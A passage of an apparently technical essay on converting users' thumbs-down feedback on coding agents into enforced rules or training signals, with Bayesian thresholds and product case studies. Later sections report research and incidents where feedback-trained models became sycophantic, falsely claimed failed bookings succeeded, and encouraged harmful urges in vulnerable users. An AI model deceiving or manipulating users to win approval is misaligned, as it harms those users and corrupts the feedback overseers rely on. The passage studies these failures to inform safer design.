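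2. It applies the rule to the case that prompted the correction. If the rule does not match, the model broadens the conditions.
3. It applies the rule to a sample of other cases. If the rule matches any that it should not, the model adds a condition, such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts.

The cycle runs up to three times. If unwanted matches still remain, the expert sees a warning. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it. The rules correct the agent's output instead of blocking its actions, but the same procedure could work for bans. For example, a draft rule that blocked deleting any folder with "cache" in its name might match both the deletion the user disliked and nine earlier deletions of scratch folders. The model would then add the folder's exact path to the rule and test it again.

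Omran and colleagues report no accuracy figures and have built the system only for invoices. In the narrowing step, adding a vendor's name may remove the unwanted matches even though the vendor had nothing to do with the error, and the rule will then miss the same error on another vendor's invoice. An earlier case can also look acceptable only because nobody noticed the mistake.

The procedure relies heavily on the expert. Someone who reviews invoices for a company sees the agent's decision laid out step by step, explains the problem, and learns which other cases the rule would affect. A written rulebook provides a standard for settling disagreements, and the company can also require a manager's approval. A developer who clicks thumbs-down has none of this support, but knows whether they would have minded the deletion if the agent had asked first.

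A rule-writing tool could use that knowledge by asking about cases that differ from the complaint in one feature. For example, it could ask whether the developer would have minded if the agent had asked first, or if the folder had been temporary. In the example with 64 rules, six correct answers would identify the right one. Few developers will answer six questions about a deleted cache, so the tool should start with the feature that would change the rule most, which here is probably whether the agent asked.

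## How much evidence a rule should need before it is enforced

The amount of evidence a candidate rule should need before it is enforced depends on how often users complain about harmless actions, how often the agent takes the action the rule would block, and how much harm would come from enforcing a bad rule or failing to enforce a good one.

### What one complaint is worth

Suppose a company runs coding agents for many developers and sorts the agents' actions into types, such as deleting a build cache or pushing without approval. In this invented example, 5% of the types deserve a ban. Developers click thumbs-down 10% of the times they see an action of one of those types, and 1% of the times they see a harmless one.

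A complaint is ten times as likely after a bad action as after a harmless one, so by Bayes' rule each complaint multiplies the odds that the type is bad by ten. Each exposure without a complaint multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. After k complaints and m silent exposures,

$$\text{odds that the type is bad} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{0.10}{0.01}\right)^{k}\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.99}\right)^{m}$$

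With no silent exposures, this gives:

| Complaints | Probability that the type deserves a ban |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 98% |

After one complaint the type is still probably harmless, because harmless types outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1 at the start.

Three complaints raise the probability that a type is bad to 98% only if they are independent. Suppose that each developer's taste is fixed, that 10% of developers dislike any given bad type and 1% dislike any given harmless type, and that whoever dislikes an action complains every time it happens. One developer's first complaint still raises the probability to 34%, but the second and third leave it there, because they would have followed whether the type was bad or harmless. Real developers are less consistent, so their repeated complaints add a little evidence. If the rule will bind only that developer's own agent,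 the repeats are more useful because they show that the first click wasn't a slip, though they don't show that anyone else would want the ban.

Misattribution makes every complaint weaker evidence. Suppose users wrongly blame an action, whether bad or harmless, for something else on a further 2% of exposures. The complaint rates become 12% for bad actions and 3% for harmless ones, so each complaint multiplies the odds that the action type is bad by only four. The chance that the type is bad is then 17% after one complaint and 77% after three.

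### Why complaints must be compared with exposures

The simplest promotion rule bans an action after a fixed number of complaints. A common action can reach that number just because users see it often. If 1% of exposures to a harmless action lead to a complaint, the action has a 58% chance of drawing at least three complaints in 300 exposures and a 94% chance in 600. If the agent keeps taking the action, a three-complaint rule will almost certainly ban it eventually.

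The same rule is slow to catch rare bad actions. A bad type of action with ten exposures has only a 7% chance of drawing three complaints. So the software is much more likely to ban running the tests, which the agent does often, than to ban an occasional destructive command.

Counting exposures corrects this. In the formula above, about 24 exposures without a complaint offset one complaint. Three complaints in three exposures are strong evidence for a ban, but three in 300 would be expected from a harmless action.

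If only one in ten objecting developers clicks, the complaint rates fall to 1% and 0.1%. A complaint still multiplies the odds by ten, but it now takes about 254 silent exposures to cancel it. When the click rate is unknown, the direction of the correction for silence is therefore more reliable than its size.

### Thresholds in code-review products

The clearest public examples come from AI code reviewers, which comment on proposed changes to a program. Adjusting them in response to complaints is not yet common. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 11% of 1,203 respondents reported scaling back AI review because of negative feedback from developers.

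*How to Make LLMs Shut Up* (Choi, 2024) describes how Greptile arrived at a threshold of three. Its reviewer left as many as ten comments on a proposal with 20 changes, and developers began to ignore all of them. The company judged about 19% of its past comments good, 2% wrong, and 79% true but too minor for developers to care about. Attempts to improve the prompts removed important comments along with the trivial ones. When Greptile asked a language model to rate each comment's severity from 1 to 10, the scores were nearly random.

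Greptile then began comparing each new comment with the team's earlier ones. It blocks a comment that closely resembles at least three different comments that developers downvoted. But if the comment also resembles three that they upvoted, Greptile lets it through, regardless of the number of downvotes. According to Choi, the share of comments that developers addressed before merging their changes rose from 19% to over 55% within two weeks.

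This is a large improvement, but it is the company's own figure, and there was no comparison group. The figure also doesn't measure how many useful comments the filter removed. If developers would address 190 of 1,000 comments, a filter that keeps all 190 and removes 655 of the others reaches 55%, but so does one that removes 732 of the others and 95 of the useful comments, half of the total. Greptile would have to show developers a random sample of blocked comments to tell these cases apart.

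The filter counts different comments rather than different people, so one developer can supply all three downvotes. It also doesn't count how often people saw each type of comment, although the exception for upvoted comments partly protects types that many people like.

Greptile's *Reducing Nitpicks* guide describes a looser test, in which the reviewer stops making a type of comment after developers have ignored it three or more times, unless it concerns a critical bug. Ignoring a comment is much weaker evidence of disapproval than downvoting it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers changed their code after 60% of valid comments from human reviewers, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools. Even at 19.2%, and assuming the outcome of each comment is independent, three valid comments of the same type have a 53% chance of all going unaddressed.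 With five such comments, there is a 95% chance that at least three will go unaddressed.

Tracking which recommendations people ignore is still useful. *Long Term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, a paper on code checks at Amazon, describes measuring the share of recommendations that lead to a change as an effective way to find poor rules. If developers often ignore a rule's recommendations, either many are false alarms or nobody can act on them. A high ignore rate is a good reason to investigate a rule, but Greptile's guide treats it as enough to silence the rule.

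Cursor's Bugbot tests candidate rules before enforcing them. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot draws these candidates from downvotes, developers' replies and problems that human reviewers caught but Bugbot missed. It evaluates each candidate against incoming pull requests, promotes it as evidence accumulates, and can later disable it if it draws consistent negative feedback. Cursor does not publish the thresholds. The more than 110,000 repositories that have enabled learning average about 0.4 learned rules each, which may mean that promotion is fairly selective or that most repositories produce little feedback.

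Zhao also reports that, before merging, developers now resolve about 78% of the bugs Bugbot finds, up from 52% in July 2025. This increase is not evidence that learned rules work, because Zhao attributes all of the improvement up to then to offline experiments on the reviewer. The figure comes from Cursor's own analysis of public repositories, in which a language model judged which comments developers had addressed. Like Greptile's figure, it leaves out useful comments that never appeared.

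Both products only change what a reviewer mentions. Wrongly blocking an agent's action can stop its work, but losing a good comment does not. Three complaints may therefore be enough to filter out a type of comment but too few to ban an action.

### Judging a rule by its complaint rate

Google has long used rates instead of counts. Its Tricorder platform runs analysers, programs that inspect code without executing it and flag likely faults, and shows their findings during code review. Developers can click "Not useful", ask the author to fix the problem, or apply a suggested fix. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, defined the "not-useful rate" of an analyser in 2015 as

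$$\text{not-useful rate} = \frac{\text{Not useful}}{\text{Not useful} + \text{Please fix} + \text{Apply fix}}$$

An analyser with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may switch the analyser off immediately, though it usually works with the author first.

A popular analyser collects more complaints than a rarely used one, but it also collects more requests for fixes, so popularity alone does not push it over the limit. One analyser checks documentation comments, and its author had brought the complaint rate below 10% when a new bug made complaints jump. The click logs helped the author find the cause, and the rate recovered after a fix nine weeks later. A system that only counted complaints would have banned the analyser permanently.

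The rate is a share of clicks, because Google could not measure how many findings developers had seen. On an average day, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, many of them on unchanged lines and not displayed, and reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 and "Not useful" on 48. The rate therefore depends on who clicks. Sadowski and colleagues note that many developers fix problems without clicking, others ignore findings they dislike, and some click by accident. They still found the rate a good measure of annoyance.

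A rate is also unreliable when there are few clicks. An analyser whose true rate is 5% has a 40% chance of receiving at least one complaint in its first ten clicks, which would put it on probation. Google sensibly tolerates temporary rises in the rate for analysers that affect few developers, but leaves the decision to somebody's judgement.

Repeated complaints can all be mistaken. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 article, describes a check that flagged calls passing too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong, but each time the developer had used a formatting code that the function did not support. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the warning to explain this. A rule that disabled checks after three complaints would have switched off a correct check within about three weeks,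 when only its warning needed rewording.

The same article sets a higher standard for checks that stop a program from building. Developers may find up to 10% of code review warnings unwelcome, but a blocking check must produce no false alarms: "the analysis should never stop the build for correct code". The team also corrects every existing violation across the company's code before switching on a blocking check. The article describes the 10% limit as a somewhat arbitrary choice that turned out to suit developers.

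ByteDance uses two measurements to decide whether to keep each of its code reviewer's 219 rules, because users' likes and dislikes are too sparse to be more than supplementary evidence (*BitsAI-CR*, 2025). People check a daily sample of comments for accuracy, and the company tracks how often developers change the lines that a comment flagged. It reviews both numbers over 14 days, with targets of around 65% accuracy and 25% of comments followed by a change. The second number includes only comments that developers saw, a count Google lacked. Using both also separates wrong rules from correct ones that nobody wants, such as a rule against writing the number 100 directly into the code.

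### Tests that allow for small samples

A sequential test decides after each exposure whether to ban the action, clear it or keep watching. The best-known version is the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. With the complaint rates of 10% and 1% from earlier, the software keeps a running score for each action type:

1. It adds ln 10, about 2.30, for each complaint.
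2. It subtracts ln(0.99/0.90), about 0.095, for each silent exposure.
3. It bans the type if the score reaches 4.50 and clears it if the score falls to −2.29.

The test uses limits from Wald's formulas, set for roughly a 1% chance of banning a harmless type and a 10% chance of clearing a bad one. It bans a type that draws two complaints within the first three exposures or three within the first 28. It clears a type that draws no complaints in the first 25. A decision takes about 30 exposures on average.

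A three-complaint rule never clears an action, so it eventually bans nearly every common one. A sequential test can have the same problem if the software restarts it every time it clears an action. Over 600 exposures, a harmless action would go through about 20 tests, each with a small chance of banning it. The software should therefore retest a cleared action only if something has changed, such as the model or the tool.

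Another approach asks how reliable the candidate rule has been so far, and discounts the answer if there is little evidence. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, use it for a guardrail, a model that decides whether to allow or refuse an agent's actions. Users report the guardrail's mistakes, and a language model turns the reports into general policies. For each policy, the system counts the cases that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. Starting from the assumption that every level of accuracy is equally likely, it computes a cautious estimate of the policy's accuracy:

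$$\text{confidence} = Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+c)\big)$$

Beta(1+s, 1+c) describes which accuracies remain plausible for a policy after s supporting cases and c contradictions. The policy's confidence is Q₀.₀₅, the value that its true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. The guardrail receives a policy only if its confidence is at least 0.55. A policy with one supporting case and no contradictions has been right 100% of the time, but its confidence is only 0.22. It needs five supporting cases to pass, or about seven if there has been one contradiction.

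The researchers simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks and reversed some of the users' reports at random. The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many bad actions the guardrail caught with how often its refusals were right, and likewise for the actions it allowed:

| Which policies the guardrail sees | Accurate reports | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 |
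| All relevant policies | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| Those with a high enough raw accuracy | not reported | 0.883 |
| Those with a high enough cautious estimate | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The evidence requirement preserved most of the benefit of learning when user reports were noisy, and it made almost no difference to the average when they were accurate. This is good evidence for requiring repeated support when feedback is unreliable, but the simulation was easier than real use because users reported every mistake the guardrail made and the errors in their reports were independent. The policies also served only as advice to a model and did not block anything by themselves.

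The count of supporting cases can also overstate the evidence for a policy. When the system writes a policy, the count includes every report from that day that recommends the same verdict, even if the reports concern different actions. Five supporting cases may therefore include only one complaint about the action the policy covers.

A hard constraint should have to pass a stricter test than the 0.55 threshold, which mathematically guarantees only that a policy's expected error rate is at most 50%. A threshold of 0.90 would require 28 supporting cases without a contradiction. Kim and colleagues present 0.55 as a starting point and advise adjusting it to the quality of the feedback and how much harm each error would do, but their experiments do not show how well this works.

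### Whose complaints should count

Some developers complain more readily than others. Suppose two developers each object to 10% of bad actions, but the first objects to 0.5% of harmless ones and the second to 5%. A complaint from the first multiplies the odds that an action was bad by 20, while one from the second only doubles them, so it takes more than four complaints from developers like the second to match one from the first. Software can weight developers this way if it knows their error rates.

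Statisticians can estimate those rates from how often raters agree about the same items, but this method gives less weight to anyone who sees a problem that others miss. It also requires several people to judge each action, so a developer working alone cannot use it.

Independent judges are more dependable than users' clicks. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes how Google used such judges to evaluate AutoCommenter, a tool that flags violations of the company's coding guidelines. Of the comments that received a click, developers had rated only 54% useful. Google asked 15 developers from other teams to judge about 370 of these comments without seeing the original ratings. They rated 60% useful, so the clicks had not been very unfair overall.

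The judges' explanations were more useful than the average because they showed that 17 guidelines repeatedly produced comments nobody could act on, for example because a guideline filled a page and the author couldn't tell which part applied. Removing these 17 would have raised the share of useful comments to 66% by the users' verdicts and 74% by the judges'. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Google chose the guidelines using the same comments. But after Google removed five more guidelines and rewrote the summaries of others, the tool reached the company's 80% target in wider use. An agent's developer could use a similar panel to review proposed bans before they apply to everyone.

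When panels are too expensive, software can require complaints from different users before it enforces a rule. In the example with fixed tastes, three complaints from one developer leave the probability at 34%, but complaints from three developers raise it to 98%. This requirement protects colleagues from one person's quirk, but not from a mistake that many people share. The developers who complained about Google's formatting check all misunderstood the same function.

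Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study how to find the limits that a varied group of users has in common. They model each user's reward for an action as a personal part plus a shared part, where the shared part is a penalty K for anything unsafe. If every run has L actions, and the personal part is never larger than R in either direction, then everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one when

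$$K > 2LR$$

With six actions and personal rewards of at most 1, the penalty must exceed 12, so the danger has to matter more than any difference in what people want from the whole task. Losing the company's database might be that bad, but a slow rebuild probably would not be.

Even then, a single model trained on everyone's comparisons also learns the personal goals of whoever supplies the most data. Lin and Brown prove that one user with a large enough share can determine the model's whole ranking. To avoid this, they learn a separate behaviour for each kind of user, then train an agent to do new tasks by switching between these behaviours. If every kind of user avoids an unsafe action, no behaviour includes it.

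On six simulated robot tasks, this method cut unsafe behaviour to 2–3% of that of an agent trained on the task alone, and kept over 90% of the performance of a method that knew the true safety rule. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the results changed by less than 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the performance of the method that knew the rule. Adding the crowd's learned reward to the task reward lost at least 0.1 on the same scale. Randomly reversing some of the preferences made the agent less safe, although it completed its tasks about as well.

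The simulated users had identical safety limits and compared pairs of runs, and a comparison conveys more than a thumbs-down on a single run. The principle still applies when promoting a rule to a ban for everybody. Such a ban should rest on objections from people who want different things, and the software should cap how much any one person can contribute.

### Trial runs

A candidate rule can also run for a while without the power to block calls. The software checks each proposed call against the rule, records the ones it would have stopped, and lets every call proceed. A person then reviews the record. Developers who write analysers for Tricorder similarly try new checks on volunteers and on existing code. Bugbot offers dry runs that run a full review and save the findings without posting them.

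Trials are especially good at catching mistaken rules that result from counting complaints. A mistaken ban on a common action matches dozens of harmless uses within days. Rare actions take much longer to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of a rule's blocks would be wrong, a reviewer needs 29 matches in a row that all deserve blocking. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 matches. If the agent deletes the cache once a week, the 29-match trial lasts more than six months, and a bad action keeps causing harm the whole time.

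The record also has to include people's judgements, because a log can show that the rule would have stopped 40 pushes but not how many of them the developer wanted. ByteDance's practice of having people check a small daily sample is a reasonable model. In the forum request *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a Cursor customer asked for a mode that keeps learned rules inactive until a person approves them, with links to the feedback behind each rule. The reviewer would then see the original complaint as well as the rule's matches.

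Labelled past runs can replace part of a trial. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and improves them using runs that users have labelled safe or unsafe. The system collects the unsafe runs that the rules missed and the safe ones they blocked, then looks for conditions that distinguish the two. It might find, for instance, that a ban on deletion should exempt temporary files. It tests each proposed edit on all the labelled runs and adopts the best one only if it improves the overall score.

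On 291 runs of coding agents and simulated household robots, the revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93, and false alarms fell by up to 94%. But the method treats every label as correct, and its main score gives missed dangers and false blocks equal weight, even though one is worse than the other for most actions.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

The threshold for blocking a single call depends only on c_block, the cost of a false block, and c_miss, the cost of wrongly allowing the call. A promoted rule applies to many calls, so the length of time a mistake lasts also matters. Let p be the probability that the action type deserves a ban. If the ban is wrong, it causes n_block false blocks before somebody removes it. If the software wrongly holds back, the agent repeats the harm n_miss times before the question comes up again. Promotion is worthwhile when the expected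 harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of false blocks:

$$p\,n_{\text{miss}}\,c_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,n_{\text{block}}\,c_{\text{block}}$$

Solving for p gives the promotion threshold:

$$p > \frac{n_{\text{block}}\,c_{\text{block}}}{n_{\text{block}}\,c_{\text{block}} + n_{\text{miss}}\,c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If both mistakes last equally long, only the costs matter. With the probabilities from the start of the section and no silent exposures, the threshold translates into a number of independent complaints:

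| Action | Cost of a false block : cost of a repeated harm | Promote above | Complaints needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data that has no backup | 1 : 50 | 2% | 0 |
| Deleting a cache that takes an hour to rebuild | 1 : 6 | 14% | 1 |
| Pushing without approval | 3 : 1 | 75% | 2 |
| Running the full test suite | 20 : 1 | 95% | 3 |

One complaint is enough to justify enforcing a rule if a repeated harm is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a false block. If it is more than 19 times as bad, the software should have a safeguard before anyone complains, because the initial 5% chance already justifies one.

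How long each mistake lasts can change these answers. A bad action draws a complaint one time in ten, so waiting for the next complaint means about ten more repeats. If the agent quietly works around a mistaken ban on deleting the cache, 100 false blocks may pass before anyone notices. The threshold then rises from 14% to 63%, and the software needs two complaints instead of one. If the agent reports each block and the developer removes a wrong rule after two false blocks, the threshold drops to about 3%, so the software can act on less evidence.

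One clear written instruction can justify a rule immediately, as in TellOnce. Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation describes a command that saves a learned rule from a single comment beginning "@cursor remember".

When the only evidence is one developer's thumbs-down with no comment, waiting for a second or third is seldom realistic. At the rate in Google's logs, one rating every four months, three complaints would take a year even if every rating were a complaint. A milder rule needs less evidence. If asking before each push does a tenth as much harm as wrongly blocking it, the promotion threshold falls from 75% to 23%, and a single complaint is enough to exceed it. The agent can then start asking after the first thumbs-down. The developer's answers will provide evidence for or against a ban much faster than further clicks would, as long as the developer reads each question before approving the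 push.

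## The same feedback used as a training signal and as a rule

A company can pool all its users' thumbs-downs and train the model on them instead of turning them into rules. The developer's complaint about the build repair then becomes one label among thousands. Random errors do far less damage in that pool than in a list of rules. Consistent bias does damage in both, and training spreads it to every user.

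### What random errors do to each

Let the correct label for an action be +1 if the user was content with it and −1 if they objected, and suppose accidents reverse each label with probability e. If an action's correct labels average μ, its recorded labels average

$$(1-e)\,\mu + e\,(-\mu) = (1-2e)\,\mu$$

Suppose the correct labels average 0.8 when the agent asks before deleting a folder and −0.4 when it deletes without asking. If accidents reverse 20% of the labels, the averages shrink to 0.48 and −0.24. Asking still scores higher, so training still favours it. This holds as long as accidents reverse fewer than half the labels. At exactly half, the labels carry no information, and above half, deleting without asking scores higher.

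More data can make up for random errors. Reversals shrink the gap between the two averages but leave individual labels about as scattered as before, so the number of labels needed for training grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction reversed. Training needs 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are reversed, and 25 times as many when 40% are. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same growth for language models under simplifying assumptions. In its experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the model stayed accurate with more labels reversed when it represented the two kinds of example very differently. A model may represent deleting a scratch folder and deleting an irreplaceable one similarly, so training would need more labels to separate them.

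Errors in one rule do not cancel errors in another. Suppose an agent takes 200 types of harmless action, and each type independently has a 1% chance of ending up under a lasting ban. That is the error rate the sequential test in the previous section aimed for. The chance of at least one false ban is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If each type of action has a 1% risk of being blocked by mistake, an agent with 200 types will have two wrongly blocked on average, and an agent with 400 has a 98% chance of at least one. To keep the chance of any mistaken block at 10% for 200 types, the software would have to hold each type's risk to about 0.05%. In training, if approvals count as 1 and disapprovals as -1, recording one of 100 approvals as a disapproval lowers the action's average only from 1 to 0.98, so the agent's behavior barely changes.

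### How training uses a single thumbs-down

KTO, the method that learns from good and bad labels alone, starts by measuring how far training has moved the model. For a call α after history h, let

$$\rho = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(\alpha\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\alpha\mid h)}$$

where π_ref is the model before this training and π_θ is its current version. KTO compares ρ with z, an estimate of the model's average drift, and gives each labelled call a value:

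$$v = \begin{cases} w_{+}\,\sigma\big(k(\rho - z)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up} \\[4pt] w_{-}\,\sigma\big(k(z - \rho)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) maps any input to a number between 0 and 1, and k controls how sharply it does so. The two weights set how much each kind of label counts. Training raises the total value, which makes approved calls more likely and disapproved calls less likely.

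The curve σ is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. If the number inside σ is −5, because the label strongly contradicts what the model has learned, the label affects the model only about 3% as strongly as it would at the steepest point. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects KTO from noise, since such a label is often a mistake. They concede that it may also keep KTO from learning from correct labels that are hard to learn. This could matter for agents, because if hundreds of users have approved a shortcut, a thumbs-down from the first user to notice the damage will have little effect on training.

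Adjusting the weights is a partial remedy. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving approvals a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of disapprovals, but they suggest favouring disapprovals where avoiding failures matters more, such as in preventing toxic output. This probably applies to an agent that can delete files. The weights also help KTO learn from unbalanced data. After the researchers discarded 90% of the approved examples and gave the rest more weight, a 7-billion-parameter model still did at least as well as one trained on full pairs.

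### How much noise training tolerates

Most experiments on label noise use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. A wrong label marks the worse answer as the better one. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that found errors in 20–40% of the labels in widely used datasets.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate model compared its answers with those of a version trained with standard DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

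| Training method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true error rate | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO, the researchers' own method | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Standard DPO's performance fell steadily. rDPO applies the same correction to every label and recovered only part of the loss. The last two methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, handle each label separately and lost nothing. RW-DPO gives a label less weight the more strongly it conflicts with the model's predictions, and can eventually treat the label as reversed. PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses similar evidence to estimate whether a label is correct, reversed or too close to call, and blends the three corresponding updates. On a different set of questions, with 30% of labels reversed,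 PLC-DPO still beat the DPO baseline 62% of the time, while rDPO's win rate fell to 27%. These noise tests did not include KTO, so the main support for its resistance to noise is the theoretical argument.

RW-DPO succeeded even though it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. A rule-writing tool cannot succeed this way, because each rule depends on whether one particular click was right. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can learn from a single label. Suppose raters prefer the better answer 90% of the time and accidents then reverse half of all labels. Even somebody who knew the true preferences would be wrong 10% of the time about whether a given label had been reversed. The error rate approaches 50% as raters' preferences get closer to even.

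An experiment with Meta's chatbots supports the case for pooling imperfect labels. *CharacterFlywheel* had three reviewers compare the same pairs of responses. One model learned from a randomly chosen reviewer's verdict on each pair, and another only from pairs on which all three agreed. On a test set of unanimous verdicts, the models scored 71.0% and 70.9%, up from 66.8% before training. Disagreement between reviewers did much more harm in the test data than in the training data. Measured against single reviewers' verdicts, the first model's improvement shrank to about one point. A company that checks its rules against raw clicks could likewise miss that one rule is better than another.

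### Why bias survives training

In the DPO experiments, the researchers reversed labels at random, whereas bias reverses them more often for some kinds of action than for others. Suppose a developer's own change broke the build, and users give a thumbs-down to 60% of accurate reports and a thumbs-up to 60% of reports that wrongly attribute the failure to the build server. Accurate reports should score +1 and false ones −1, but their averages are −0.2 and +0.2. More clicks with the same bias would only strengthen the model's learned preference for the false report.

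Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a simpler simulation, where they could measure the angle between the preference a model learned and the true one. With correct labels, the average error was about 0.15. It rose to 0.38 when they reversed labels at random, and to 0.59 when they tied the reversals to an irrelevant feature. RW-DPO reduced the last figure only to 0.57. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) warn in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that deliberately chosen reversals can do even more harm.

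Training can also amplify a bias. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and biased raters give agreement an extra reward equal to β, the constant that sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. Under the RLHF formula, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, and the probability rises to 40%. If the company halves β so that training changes the model more, the probability reaches 65%, even though the raters' extra reward for agreement is the same as before.

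Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this mechanism on factual questions from users who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. They scored sets of agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, which predict human ratings. For 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. So the same training pressure can make a model more honest or more flattering, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

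### The GPT-4o update

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a failure of this kind. This new version of GPT-4o combined the reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

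OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because some of them also favoured models that please users. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

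OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made together, so it does not establish how much of the flattery came from the reward based on thumbs ratings. Still, having a huge number of ratings did not prevent the flattery.

### Models that learned to target vulnerable users

Flattery is a fairly mild result of training on user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced much worse behaviour in simulations. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other models play the users and rate its replies. They trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

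In one setting, an agent's booking tool always failed, and users could not see the tool calls. Users gave bad ratings when the agent admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. A coding agent could similarly mislead a developer who rates its closing message without checking whether the tests passed.

In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs again. The researchers made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning these users would reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from their background descriptions, and the effect persisted when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

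Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the agent stopped lying about success and discouraged users from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original, and the scores did not change when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

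The researchers found similar behaviour in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they tested no real users and acknowledged that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. Later evidence from Meta's real users supports the milder findings. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that people often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying goodnight, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups learned to reward flattery. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, so the model scored long answers higher than questions. An agent trained on such scores could learn not to ask before it deletes something.

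Meta concluded that the predictor was unsuitable as a direct reward and used it only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. Neither Meta nor Shapira and colleagues tested whether models single out vulnerable users, so the evidence that they do still comes from simulation.

### What rules do better

A developer who suspects a rule is wrong can read it, check why it exists if the software has kept the original complaint, and delete it without changing anything else. Removing the effect of one click from a trained model is harder. When a GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI's fastest remedy was to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads. Restoring the earlier model took about another 24 hours and discarded the whole update, including any improvements.

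A company can also limit a rule to one user. Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce behaviour that applies only to certain users too, but in their case nobody had asked for the behaviour and the usual tests missed it. If a rule affected 2% of users, the software's records would list the rule and the names of those users.

The other advantage of rules is that they can prevent rare but serious harm. Suppose a shortcut saves a minute in 999 tasks out of 1,000 and destroys a week's work, or 2,400 minutes, in the remaining one. Users approve it 999 times and disapprove once, so its labels average 0.998 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training therefore strongly favours the shortcut, even though users lose an average of 1.4 minutes per task, because a thumbs-down counts the same whether the user lost a minute or a week. Giving disapprovals 1,000 times the weight would correct this case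 but would give the same extra weight to every complaint about a clumsy sentence. A ban on the shortcut applies however many users approve of it.

### Options between training and a ban

Constrained optimisation enforces the kind of average limit described in the first section, such as one cache deletion in ten tasks. Training subtracts a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward for each deletion. Suppose that without the penalty, the odds that the agent deletes the cache during a task would be o, and the developer will accept at most a share ε of tasks with a deletion. The penalty multiplies the odds by exp(−λ/β), so the smallest penalty that meets the limit is

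$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\;\beta \ln\frac{o\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

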